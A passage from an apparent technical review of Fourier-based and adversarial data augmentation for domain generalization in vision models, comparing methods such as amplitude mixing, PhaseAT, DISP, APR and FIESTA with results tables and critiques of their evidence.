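| Both, with gradient-based weights | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

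Amplitude mixing accounts for most of the gain on all four datasets. The gradient adds 0.3 to 2.9 points over the low-frequency mask, the best of three fixed masks.

D-GAP's forerunner, Frequency-Pixel Connect, from *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, is nearly the same but draws one random mixing weight for all frequencies. It scored 36.3 on iWildCam, 96.3 on Camelyon17 and 38.3 on BirdCalls, so the gradient seems to matter only for the bird recordings. Its Galaxy10 score of 62.3 is not comparable with D-GAP's because the baseline was also lower, at 49.5. Using the gradient also slows training, with one step taking 90 milliseconds for D-GAP, 63 for FACT and 24 for ERM.

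Mixing the most sensitive frequencies makes sense only if they contain style. But D-GAP measures sensitivity by the gradient of the label loss, which may follow content as well as style, as it does in ADA. To test this, *D-GAP* compares the most sensitive tenth of frequencies between pairs of images. On Office-Home, the overlap was 0.30 for images from the same domain but different classes, and 0.28 for images of the same class from different domains. On Galaxy10, the figures were 0.56 and 0.54. If sensitivity mainly followed style, the overlap should have been much higher for images from the same domain than for images of the same class.

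### Attacking the phase

PhaseAT, the method of Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseAT*, keeps every amplitude fixed and searches for phase changes that raise the classifier's loss. It first separates the brightness of an image from its colour and transforms only the brightness. The phase change $\delta$ starts at zero, and the method updates it five times:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\eta\,W\,\mathrm{sign}(G_\delta)\big)$$

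$G_\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the phases, and $W$ is the size of that gradient at each frequency, rescaled to between 0 and 1. After the last update, PhaseAT rebuilds the image, restores its colour, and trains the network equally on the original and altered versions with the same label.

With the step size $\eta=0.2$ that Sharshar and colleagues used, five updates can shift a phase by at most 1 radian (57 degrees). This moves a wave by 16% of its wavelength, which is about 10 pixels for a 64-pixel wavelength and less than one pixel for a 4-pixel wavelength. Most phases shift much less, because only the most sensitive frequency has a weight of 1. The formula for $G_\delta$ includes the wave's amplitude as a factor, so the weights probably favour strong waves, which are mostly low frequencies.

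Sharshar and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, which contains slides from five medical centres. The table shows average accuracy on the other four centres after training on one. RAS⁴DG is an earlier method that randomizes amplitudes.

| Training centre | ERM | RAS⁴DG | PhaseAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 58.6 |

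When trained on the remaining centre, 0, PhaseAT scored 71.3, 2.2 points more than the best competing method. The paper's headline gain of 22 points over ERM comes from training on centre 2. But RAS⁴DG gains 20 points there by changing the amplitudes, so most of that gain does not require attacking the phase.

The ERM baseline was also very weak. Its 52% accuracy is close to guessing if the two classes, tumour and no tumour, are equally common. These networks started from random weights. When Sharshar and colleagues trained on four centres and started from ImageNet weights, ERM averaged 90.7% and PhaseAT 91.7%. PhaseAT's accuracy was 6.2 points higher than ERM's on centre 2 but 5.7 points lower on centre 4.

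PhaseAT also improved grading of the severity of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. When training on three datasets and testing on a held-out one, average accuracy rose from 51.8 to 58.1.

The most informative results are those of the ablation on Camelyon17, with four training centres and random initial weights.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 77.9 |
| Adversarial amplitude, phase fixed | 77.9 |
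| Adversarial amplitude and phase | 78.5 |
| Random phase changes | 81.9 |
| Adversarial phase without the weights $W$ | 56.5 |
| PhaseAT | 85.7 |

Random phase changes account for 4.0 of the 7.8 points that PhaseAT gains over ERM, and using the gradient adds the other 3.8. The gain also depends on keeping colour unchanged. Accuracy was 78.6 when the attack changed the red, green and blue channels.

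### Phase noise inside a network

Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026), in *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, also disturb the phase, but they use random noise and apply it to the features in a network's early layers. A layer's output consists of many channels, each of which is a small image with its own Fourier transform. Their method, DISP, changes the phase of channel $c$ to

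$$\varphi'_c=\varphi_c+\rho\big(\kappa z+\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,z_c\big)$$

within a chosen band of frequencies. The noise $z$ is common to all channels, $z_c$ is specific to one, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. The noise is scaled so that $\rho$ is the typical size of the phase change in radians.

They trained a small object detector on ordinary photographs and tested it on clip art, watercolours and COCO, a second collection of photographs. The scores are mean average precision.

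| Training | Clip art | Watercolour | COCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 4.6 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Amplitude mix on features | 6.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| DISP, $\rho=0.1$ | 6.7 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| DISP, $\rho=0.5$ | 4.5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| DISP, $\rho=0.9$ | 5.0 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

Phase noise of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, does slightly better than amplitude mix, while noise of 0.5 radians gives no gain. The paper reports that the average falls from 13.7 with the weakest noise to 10.4 with the strongest, but those averages include the training domain. In a second experiment, on damaged power-line insulators in simulated snow, rain and fog, the averages were 47.1 without perturbation, 48.4 with amplitude mix and 48.7 with DISP. Benelmostafa and Baroud do not treat these small leads over amplitude mix as a large improvement.

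Benelmostafa and Baroud mainly study how different perturbations move the features. They measure how far the features move, how much the relations between channels change, whether objects or background move more, and how much of the movement falls outside the main directions in which the original features vary. Several of the better methods had similar values on these measures. Benelmostafa and Baroud suggest that perturbations that generalize well may share a range of values, but they identified this range using results on the target domains. Testing the idea would require choosing a perturbation using source data alone.

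### Can protecting and disturbing the phase both help?

PhaseAT raises accuracy even though it alters the phase, which Xu and colleagues preserve because they regard it as content. If they are right, PhaseAT damages the content of its training images while keeping their labels, which should lower accuracy. On Camelyon17, D-GAP's amplitude mixing also raises accuracy, and it leaves the phase intact.

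One explanation is that small phase changes leave the content recognizable. Sharshar and colleagues see their altered images as a test of structure, in which the network must still recognize tissue whose parts are slightly out of place. How much of an image survives can be calculated. If every wave keeps its amplitude $A$ and its phase changes by $\delta$, the correlation between the old and new images, leaving out average brightness, is

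$$\frac{\sum A^2\cos\delta}{\sum A^2}$$

A change of 0.1 radians at every frequency gives a correlation of 0.995, and a change of 1 radian gives 0.54. Random changes spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian give about 0.84. This may be why accuracy dropped to 21 points below ERM when the weights $W$ were removed from PhaseAT, since every phase can then move the full distance. Sharshar and colleagues also found that too many update steps lowered accuracy, and DISP stopped helping when its noise became stronger. These results fit the idea that phase contains content but a network benefits from tolerating small errors in it.

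Another explanation is that any strong perturbation that preserves the label acts as a regularizer, because it makes the training images harder to memorize. The success of random phase changes supports this, since they need no information about what the network relies on. But in the same ablation, attacking the amplitude gave no gain, which counts against this explanation. The measurements by Benelmostafa and Baroud also suggest that the kind of change matters. On the insulator images, DISP and a method that perturbs the mean and spread of each channel moved the features by similar amounts, 33% and 34% of their original size. But DISP scored 48.7, while the other method scored 44.7, which is lower than training without any perturbation.

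The amplitude attack is a weak control. A limit on phase in radians has no natural equivalent for amplitude, so the attack's strength may have been wrong. RAS⁴DG gained 3.7 points over ERM on the same task by randomizing amplitudes. A fairer comparison would apply random and adversarial changes to both amplitude and phase, and adjust all four so that the changed images correlate equally with the originals.

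Whether disturbing the phase works may also depend on the kind of image. A tumour can appear anywhere on a slide, and a classifier may be able to recognize it from the size and density of its cells, which affect the amplitudes. Phase could then contain less of the content than it does in a drawing of a giraffe, which is little more than an outline. Sharshar and colleagues tested PhaseAT only on medical images, so a test on the sketches in PACS would help show whether the method also works when the label depends on an outline.

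## Whether training on augmented inputs makes a model rely on content

The fourth premise is that a network trained on altered images comes to rely on content. Accuracy on an unseen domain is only indirect evidence for this, because a network that learns to use outlines but still uses grass will also do better on sketches, which have no grass. Such a network may still classify a dog in a meadow as a horse, whereas one that relies on outlines will classify it as a dog.

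### The second-order argument for amplitude mix

Xu and colleagues give a five-step mathematical argument that mixing amplitudes makes a network rely on phase. Let $g(x)$ again be the features in the last hidden layer, $W$ the weights of the linear classifier that turns those features into class scores, and $x'$ a randomly altered version of $x$.

1. Take the average loss over the altered versions of one image, $\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W^\top g(x'),y)\big]$.
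2. Expand it to second order around the average features $\bar g=\mathbb{E}[g(x')]$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W^\top g(x'),y)\big]\approx\ell(W^\top\bar g,y)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^\top H\Delta\big],\qquad \Delta=W^\top\big(\bar g-g(x')\big)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores. The first-order term is zero because deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

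3. With cross-entropy loss, the second term is never negative, and it penalizes weights on features that vary. Training therefore pushes those weights towards zero.
4. Amplitude mix leaves the phase alone. Features derived from phase, $g_p$, should therefore hardly move, while features derived from amplitude, $g_a$, should move more: $|g_p(x')-g_p(x)|<\zeta$ and $|g_a(x')-g_a(x)|>\epsilon$, where $\zeta$ is small and $\epsilon\ge\zeta$.
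5. The weights on $g_a$ therefore shrink towards zero, and the classifier relies on $g_p$.

The expansion is sound, but step 3 is too strong. The first term favors any feature that predicts the label, so a useful amplitude feature can keep some of its weight despite the penalty. The argument also holds the features fixed while the classifier's weights adjust. In a real network the featurizer trains too, and it can reduce the penalty by making an amplitude feature vary less, for instance by learning to distinguish an image's own amplitude peaks from those of its partner. The penalty then no longer pushes down the classifier's weight on that feature.

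Step 4 assumes most of what the argument should prove. Xu and colleagues say only that the two inequalities are "reasonable", but nothing in training makes a network's features split into a phase group and an amplitude group. Even an edge detector belongs to both. Doubling the amplitude of every wave leaves the phases unchanged but doubles the contrast of each edge, and therefore the detector's response. The inequalities also use the wrong quantity. If every alteration raised an amplitude feature by the same amount, the feature would satisfy the second inequality but have no variance, so the penalty would not affect it.

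### Two features, with and without mixing

A small example shows when the argument works. A classifier distinguishes horses from dogs using two features. Both equal 1 in every original image of a horse and −1 in every original image of a dog. The alteration leaves the first feature unchanged and adds 1 or −1 to the second with equal probability. The weights $(1,1)$ and the weights $(2,0)$ classify the original images with the same confidence, so any difference in their losses comes from the alteration.

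| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss on altered horses | 0.181 | 0.127 |
| Probability of "horse" if the second feature is missing (0) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Probability of "horse" if the first feature is missing (0) | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The second-order term predicts a difference in loss of 0.052, close to the true 0.054, and training favors $(2,0)$. This is the right choice if the first feature is the horse's outline and the second is its coat colour. A sketch has no coat colour, and $(2,0)$ raises the probability of "horse" from 0.73 to 0.88.

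Now suppose the second feature detects the horse's outline but also responds to its coat and the lighting, so amplitude mixing changes it. The first feature is the position of the horizon, which depends mainly on phase and predicts "horse" because the training horses stand in open fields. The losses are the same as before, so training again favors $(2,0)$, and the penalty moves weight from the feature that detects the animal to the one that detects the background. When a horse is photographed indoors, with no horizon behind it, the probability of "horse" falls from 0.73 to 0.50. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of misleading correlations, warns more generally that a model may come to rely on other spurious cues while its developers reduce its reliance on one.

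The penalty can also shrink without the classifier changing which features it uses. Like the regularizer implied by ADA, it vanishes as the network's confidence in the label approaches 1. Raising the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(5,5)$ lowers the second-order term from 0.052 to 0.0006, although the classifier still weights both features equally. The exact loss on altered horses falls to 0.003. Mixing therefore favors steady features, but it does not ensure that a confident network stops using unsteady ones.

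### Joining one image's phase to another's amplitude

Images that combine two objects test more directly which cue a network uses. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) replaced the Fourier amplitudes of a revolver picture with those of a jigsaw puzzle picture. People still saw a revolver, but a convolutional network classified the picture as a jigsaw puzzle. Exchanging the amplitudes between pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs also exchanged the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely too much on amplitude unless their training prevents it.

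Their remedy, APR, has two versions. APR-P swaps the full amplitude between images and gives each result the label of the image that supplied its phase. APR-S makes two randomly augmented versions of a single image and combines the phase of one with the amplitude of the other. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error across four types of network fell from 29.0% with ordinary training to 19.7% with APR-P, 12.2% with APR-S and 10.0% with both.

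If APR worked by breaking the link between amplitude and label, APR-P should have done better than APR-S. In APR-S, the amplitude comes from another version of the same image, so it still belongs to the right class. However, the comparison does not isolate this effect, because APR-S also uses standard augmentations that APR-P lacks. These augmentations come from the earlier method AugMix, which had an error of 12.5% without recombining amplitude and phase. They therefore probably account for most of APR-S's advantage over APR-P.

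In experiments by Xu and colleagues, phase-only training usually lowered accuracy within the training domain, so a network that had stopped using amplitude should do slightly worse on uncorrupted images. With both versions of APR, the error on uncorrupted images fell from 5.4% to 4.7% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 23.9% to 24.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with the network learning to use phase better while still using amplitude, although APR might also have improved accuracy just by reducing overfitting.

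Chen and colleagues also trained one network to predict both labels of a recombined image, with one output for the image that supplied the phase and another for the image that supplied the amplitude. The more weight they gave the phase label, the better the network did on corrupted images. This result supports APR-P's choice of label, but it doesn't measure which cue a trained network uses. They do not report how often predictions follow the phase before or after training with APR.

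Even a high rate after training would be ambiguous, because APR-P trains the network to follow phase on this kind of image. The network could learn to follow phase only when it detects the artefacts of a swap, and still use amplitude in ordinary photographs. A better test would alter the amplitude cue in a way the network has not seen. The frequency-shortcut test of He and colleagues comes closer to this, and FACT made little difference in that test.

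In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) measured how often networks' predictions follow phase, using 2,488 pairs of images from 100 ImageNet classes. When he swapped the phases of the images themselves, predictions followed the image that supplied the phase only about 14% of the time. He then made the swap inside four trained networks, keeping the size of each feature from one image and taking its "phase" from the other. By the last block, predictions followed the phase in 75% to 91% of cases.

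This does not show that the networks rely on content. For ordinary networks such as ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, those figures refer to the sign of each feature, and a feature has a sign whether it detects grass or hooves. The experiment shows how a network encodes its decision, but not which parts of the image it used to reach that decision. Yıldırım did not compare networks trained with and without amplitude changes, although the same measurement on the input images would suit that comparison.

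### Shape against texture

In the best-known cue-conflict test, which predates APR, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture, while people mostly named the shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that such images show which cue determines the answer when the two disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network that names the texture may still have information about the shape in its hidden layers.

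The usual score is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of correct answers of either kind. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) objects that this mixes up a network's preference with its ability to recognize either cue. Suppose a network names the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 60%, for a shape score of 0.25. If training on altered images lowers the texture figure to 20%, the score doubles to 0.5, although the network recognizes no more shapes than before. The score is also 0.5 if training instead raises the shape figure to 60% and leaves texture alone, so it does not distinguish getting worse at recognizing texture from getting better at recognizing shape.

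The images can also give misleading results. Putting one object's texture onto another's shape often damages one or both cues, and even people find many of the resulting images hard to recognize. Some tests count only answers that match one of the two classes used to make the image, so a network can seem to have recognized a shape when its first choice was something else.

### Datasets in which a shortcut always works

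Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, separated the two outcomes more cleanly by building three datasets in which a known shortcut always predicts the class. In the first, each MNIST digit is coloured according to its class. In the second, each CIFAR-10 photograph has a small patch in the top left corner whose colour indicates the class. In the third, the patch is always red, and its position indicates the class. They tested each network with the shortcut in place, and again after replacing it with an average colour or patch that contains no information about the class.

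Ordinary training finds the shortcut and little else. Their remedy is to remove the shortcut from copies of the training images:

1. Train a first classifier normally, so that its features represent the shortcut.
2. Train an encoder and a decoder to rebuild each image from the first classifier's features and the encoder's output. Extra losses on images that combine the parts of two originals push the shortcut out of the encoder's output, which should then contain everything else.
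3. Train the decoder to produce a second version of each image on which a final classifier is as uncertain as possible, while the encoder's output for it stays the same.
4. Train the final classifier on both the originals and these "entropic" images, with the original labels.

The uncertainty in step 3 is the entropy of the prediction, which ME-ADA also uses. The table shows accuracy with a ResNet-18.

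| Dataset | Ordinary, shortcut present | Ordinary, shortcut removed | Entropic, shortcut present | Entropic, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 100 | 18.8 | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Coloured patch | 100 | 10.3 | 93.8 | 78.9 |
| Patch position | 100 | 10.0 | 98.0 | 75.6 |

With ten classes, guessing scores about 10%. A network trained normally on the CIFAR-10 photographs without patches scores 77.4%, so entropic training found nearly everything that the classifier could learn about the objects. But it did not make the classifier ignore the patches. If it had, accuracy would be the same with and without the shortcut, whereas the gaps are 15 and 22 points. This is the clearest example of a network that uses more cues instead of better ones. (The coloured digits can't settle the matter, because shape alone already gives 99.4%.)

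Duboudin and colleagues intended this result, arguing that what a network learns first usually mixes useful and misleading cues, so discarding all of it would waste information. However, their test images contain a neutral shortcut, so the network did not have to choose between an object and a patch that contradicts it. A photograph of a horse with the patch for "aeroplane" would be a harder test. The gain was smaller, from 49.1% to 54.4%, on BAR, a set of photographs of activities such as climbing, whose usual backgrounds mostly change at test time.

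The ablation shows that changing a shortcut is not enough to remove it. Without the entropy term, accuracy on patch position fell from 67.3% to 17.3% in a smaller version of the system. The decoder replaced each red patch with a brown one in the same place, which was just as good a cue. Amplitude mix would probably fail on this dataset for a similar reason. It preserves the phase, which contains most of the information about a patch's position, so a network that learned to rely on phase could still use the shortcut.

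### Adversarial training and backgrounds

The gradient methods have a different problem. Evidence from adversarial training suggests that perturbing images to raise the loss can increase reliance on misleading cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, first derived this for a linear model with weights $\theta$, in which only some "core" features determine the output and other, spurious features are correlated with them. If an attacker can move the input by at most $\epsilon$, the expected squared loss becomes

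$$\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the loss without an attack. The type of norm $\|\theta\|_q$ depends on how one measures the attack. If the limit is on the ordinary Euclidean length of the change (an $\ell_2$ attack), it is the Euclidean length of $\theta$. If the limit is on the largest change to any one feature (an $\ell_\infty$ attack), it is the sum of the absolute weights.

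Suppose a core feature and a spurious one are always equal in training. A model that uses only the core feature has weights $(1,0)$, and one that uses both equally has weights $(0.5,0.5)$. They make the same predictions, but the Euclidean length of the weights is 1 for the first and 0.71 for the second. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks therefore favors the model that uses both features, because the attacker has to divide the attack between them. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks the two models do equally well, since the absolute weights sum to 1 in both. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of one third on that feature alone is enough, and training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks favors relying on it entirely.

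Moayeri and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds in ten ResNets adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In ImageNet-9, an object can appear on a background from another image of its own class or from an image of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a network uses the background. This difference was larger than with ordinary training for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest $\ell_2$ attacks, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. In Waterbirds, most training images show land birds on land and water birds on water. Breaking this pattern reduced accuracy more for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$ networks than for ordinarily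 trained ones.

Lower accuracy could explain part of this. The same ResNet-50 scored 56.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training, and *Corner Cases* (2025) describes earlier research in which more accurate models relied less on backgrounds. In a few cases, $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge their theoretical model doesn't predict.

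Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible explanation. They train a linear classifier, perturb its training data along its gradient, and train a second classifier on the result. In their analysis and in experiments on artificial data, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature when its correlation with the label is moderate. The perturbations also help when the correlation is very strong, if the core feature separates the classes more easily than the spurious feature does.

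A perturbation can favor whichever feature already separates the classes more easily. Suppose, for example, that both features vary by the same amount within each class, and their class averages lie 2 (core) and 1 (spurious) from the boundary. A perturbation of 0.5 moves both averages closer to the boundary, to 1.5 and 0.5, so the core feature goes from twice as strong as the spurious one to three times as strong. If the spurious feature starts out stronger, the same perturbation increases its relative strength instead.

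These results apply most directly to label-gradient perturbation. Neither group of researchers tested ADA, which also follows the label gradient but moves images further and keeps the originals in the training set. If the same rule holds for ADA, perturbing images along the label gradient will help least when the grass is easier to learn than the horse, which is when help is most needed.

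## Which augmented inputs keep their labels and which shifts they cover

A stronger alteration tends to cover more of the shifts the model will meet (premise 3), but it is also more likely to make the label wrong (premise 2). How badly the two premises conflict depends on which image features the alteration changes.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) models an image as $x=f(h_d,h_y)$, where the domain causes the features $h_d$, such as the colours of a landscape, and the label causes the features $h_y$, such as an animal's shape. A hidden common cause, such as the country where the photos were taken, can link domain and label. In Switzerland, cows are more common than camels and pasture is more common than desert, so pasture predicts "cow" although neither causes the other.

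Moving some cows into a desert would break the link. In causal terms this is an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$, because it sets the landscape without regard to the label. Augmentation can simulate an intervention on existing photographs if

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big)=f\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),h_y\big)$$

In other words, altering the finished photograph must give the same picture as changing the landscape before taking it.

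We can use the equation to state both premises exactly. An alteration preserves the label if it leaves $h_y$ unchanged. The altered images cover a target domain if every style $h_d$ in the target occurs among them with every class. If deserts appear only behind camels in the training set, for example, the network learns to treat a desert as evidence for the label "camel".

To choose augmentations, Ilse and colleagues train a domain classifier with each of ten standard ones in turn. They keep the one that lowers the domain classifier's accuracy most, along with any statistically tied with it, and train the label classifier with those.

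| Dataset | ERM | Selected augmentations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS (AlexNet) | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

The procedure selected rotation for the rotated digits, hue and translation for Colored MNIST, and four kinds of colour change for PACS. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label reverses at test time. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that ignores colour can score at most 75%. The 74.1% result is close to that limit.

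Using all ten augmentations scored below ERM on the rotated digits and on PACS. Random rotation alone drastically lowered the score on PACS. Ilse and colleagues suggest that ERM benefits from animals and people usually being upright. Rotation keeps the label correct but removes a cue that works in all four domains, which is why the definition above refers to $h_y$ and not just to the label.

The selection rule measures only how much domain information an augmentation removes, so it would choose one that turned every image solid grey, even though this would also erase the information needed to predict the label. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that they usually cannot check whether an alteration damages $h_y$, so preserving the labels depends on which augmentations are on the candidate list. Some damage is tolerable, though. In an artificial regression task with five style and five content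 features, adding noise to at least three style features gave a lower test error than ERM, even when the noise also affected content features.

### When colour, contrast or texture determines the label

Which features belong to $h_y$ depends on the task. In *Integrating Frequency Guidance into Multi-source Domain Generalization for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025) compare vibration signals from machine bearings with the same type of fault in three sizes. The amplitudes form a separate group for each size, while the phases overlap. Amplitude is style in their task because they treat the sizes as domains. If the task were to estimate how far the damage has progressed, amplitude would be content, as it is when the task is to count stripes.

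However, the comparison does not show that phase identifies the fault. It includes only one type of fault, and the phases would also overlap if they contained no information about faults.

Colour is a problem in street scenes because it distinguishes grass from pavement, as Saito and Hotta point out. They trained networks on GTA5 and tested them on three sets of real street images. Mean intersection over union was 64.2 for their baseline, 63.2 with FACT and 61.2 with RaffeSDG, which weakens the low frequencies by a different amount in each colour channel. Their own method, which weakens all three channels equally, scored 65.6.

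Using separate filters for the three channels lowered the score to 64.7, which supports the argument about colour. But this version still beat the baseline, so distorted colour may not be the only reason FACT and RaffeSDG scored below it.

### Outlining organs in medical scans

Medical segmentation is a more favourable case because the label is an organ's outline, which can stay the same when the organ's brightness changes. *FIESTA* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) trains on scans of one type or from one hospital and tests on others. It reports Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions. SLAug, an earlier method, changes the contrast of each organ separately.

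| Training and test data | ERM | SLAug | FIESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen, CT to MRI | 77.3 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| Abdomen, MRI to CT | 62.4 | 83.1 | 84.2 |
| Heart, one MRI sequence (bSSFP) to another (LGE) | 76.0 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| Prostate, one site to five others | 56.6 | 69.5 | 72.3 |

The gains over ERM are large, but SLAug achieves most of them without changing the Fourier transform. On the prostate scans, FIESTA still scores about 13 points below networks trained on the target site.

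FIESTA alters each scan in four steps:

1. Find the directions in the spectrum with the most and the least amplitude. Make one version of the scan without a wedge of amplitudes around the strongest direction, and another in which the two wedges trade places.
2. Build a phase-only image, smooth it with a filter that keeps edges sharp, multiply both versions by it and average them.
3. Repeat the first two steps on a copy of the scan in which the contrast of each labelled organ has changed separately, sometimes to the point of inversion.
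4. Blend the two results according to where the network is uncertain. If it is too uncertain about the organs overall, add the two results without this weighting.

As safeguards, step 2 reinforces the outlines, step 3 uses the known labels to keep each contrast change inside an organ, and step 4 avoids excessive augmentation while the network is still unreliable. Averaged over three of the tasks, steps 1 and 2 together added 12.1 points, step 3 another 3.7 and step 4 another 1.3. No tested version combined both amplitude changes without the phase-only image, so it is unclear how much damage that image prevents.

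Oh and colleagues also replaced FIESTA's Fourier changes with random amplitude mixing, keeping the rest of the system, and it did worse than FIESTA in every scenario. They suspect that indiscriminate mixing takes images too far from the source distribution. But distance alone can't be the problem, because MRI scans are also far from CT scans, and inverting an organ's contrast is also a drastic change.

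These safeguards protect outlines but not every medical label. LGE, the second heart sequence in the table, makes scarred muscle appear bright. Changing that brightness does no harm in FIESTA's task, which is to outline the heart's chambers and muscular wall. If the task were to mark the scar, brightness would be content, and altering the contrast could remove the evidence for the label.

### The limits of mixing within one source

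Amplitude mix averages amplitudes, so a mixed image's amplitude at each frequency stays within the range found in the training images. This includes frequency zero, which sets the overall brightness. If every training image has an average brightness between 90 and 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, so does every mixed image, at least before clipping. Amplitude mix therefore cannot produce a night scene with an average brightness of 30.

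Saito and Hotta similarly argue that mixing does not necessarily help if all the images share a camera and lighting conditions. This problem is more serious when the source images vary little, as with scans from one machine. On PACS, FACT did about as well when it mixed images within a domain as when it mixed them across domains, perhaps because the images within each domain already vary a lot.

Weakening amplitudes can produce images outside the range of the source. Saito and Hotta's filter multiplies the amplitude at frequency zero by a random number between 0 and 1, which darkens the image. After training on Cityscapes, a set of real street images, their method raised the score at night from 55.6 to 58.8, and the darkening may explain part of that gain. But the score in rain fell from 75.2 to 69.2, and the average over night, snow, fog and rain fell from 71.0 to 70.2. Saito and Hotta suspect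 that the network came to rely more on high frequencies, where raindrops appear. Whether an alteration helps depends on the source as well as the target, since the same method raised the score in rain from 61.6 to 64.6 when they trained on GTA5 instead.

### New styles and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two ways in which a target can differ from the training data. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and target distributions, and let $z$ stand for features that do not determine the label. Let $S$ contain the features that occur in only one of the two distributions and $T$ those that occur in both. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then

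$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

Going from photographs to sketches is a diversity shift. A correlation shift occurs when the training data contain both pastures and deserts but show cows mostly on pasture, while the target shows cows mostly in deserts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable linked to both features and labels, like the country in the cow example.

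Diversity shift counts training styles that the target lacks as well as target styles that the training set lacks, so it measures more than a lack of coverage. If the training set is half photographs and half paintings, and the target contains only sketches, the diversity shift is 1. If augmentation turns a third of the training set into perfect sketches, no target style is missing, but the remaining photographs and paintings still produce a diversity shift of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

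Ye and colleagues estimate both shifts by training a network to tell training images from target images and comparing the distributions of its features. With a ResNet-18, their estimates for PACS range from 0.56 to 0.97 for diversity shift and never exceed 0.003 for correlation shift. PACS may still contain misleading cues. If grass never appears in sketches, for example, its correlation with the label cannot change there, so it counts only towards diversity shift. The estimates are also rough. With another network, one was 2.68, although the definition does not allow values above 1. Because the method requires target images, nobody can use it to choose an augmentation for an unseen domain.

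Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods, but they did not test CrossGrad or amplitude mix. The closest methods they tested are Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, and SagNet, which randomizes style inside the network. Diversity shift dominates the first four datasets in the table, and correlation shift dominates the last three.

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | SagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
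| PACS | 81.5 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Office-Home | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 42.6 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 29.9 | 27.6 | 30.5 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 87.5 | 85.8 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 72.5 | 69.8 |

None of the 15 methods consistently beat ERM on both kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues rank SagNet above ERM on diversity shift, but SagNet gets a full point in their ranking for leading ERM by 0.1 on PACS, and its average over the four datasets is slightly lower than ERM's. SagNet trails ERM by more on CelebA and NICO, so randomizing style in general does not seem to help when a correlation changes.

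Augmentation can still help with correlation shift if it randomizes the misleading cue itself, as random hue did on Colored MNIST. Amplitude mix would only weaken such a cue. Suppose every image has a red or green tint that matches its label 90% of the time, and the two tints are equally common. With $\eta=1$, half of the images are mixed with a partner of the same tint. When the tints differ, the image's own tint remains stronger half of the time. The stronger tint is therefore the original one in 75% of mixed images, and it matches the label in 70%, compared with 50% for a completely random tint.

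### Targeted augmentations

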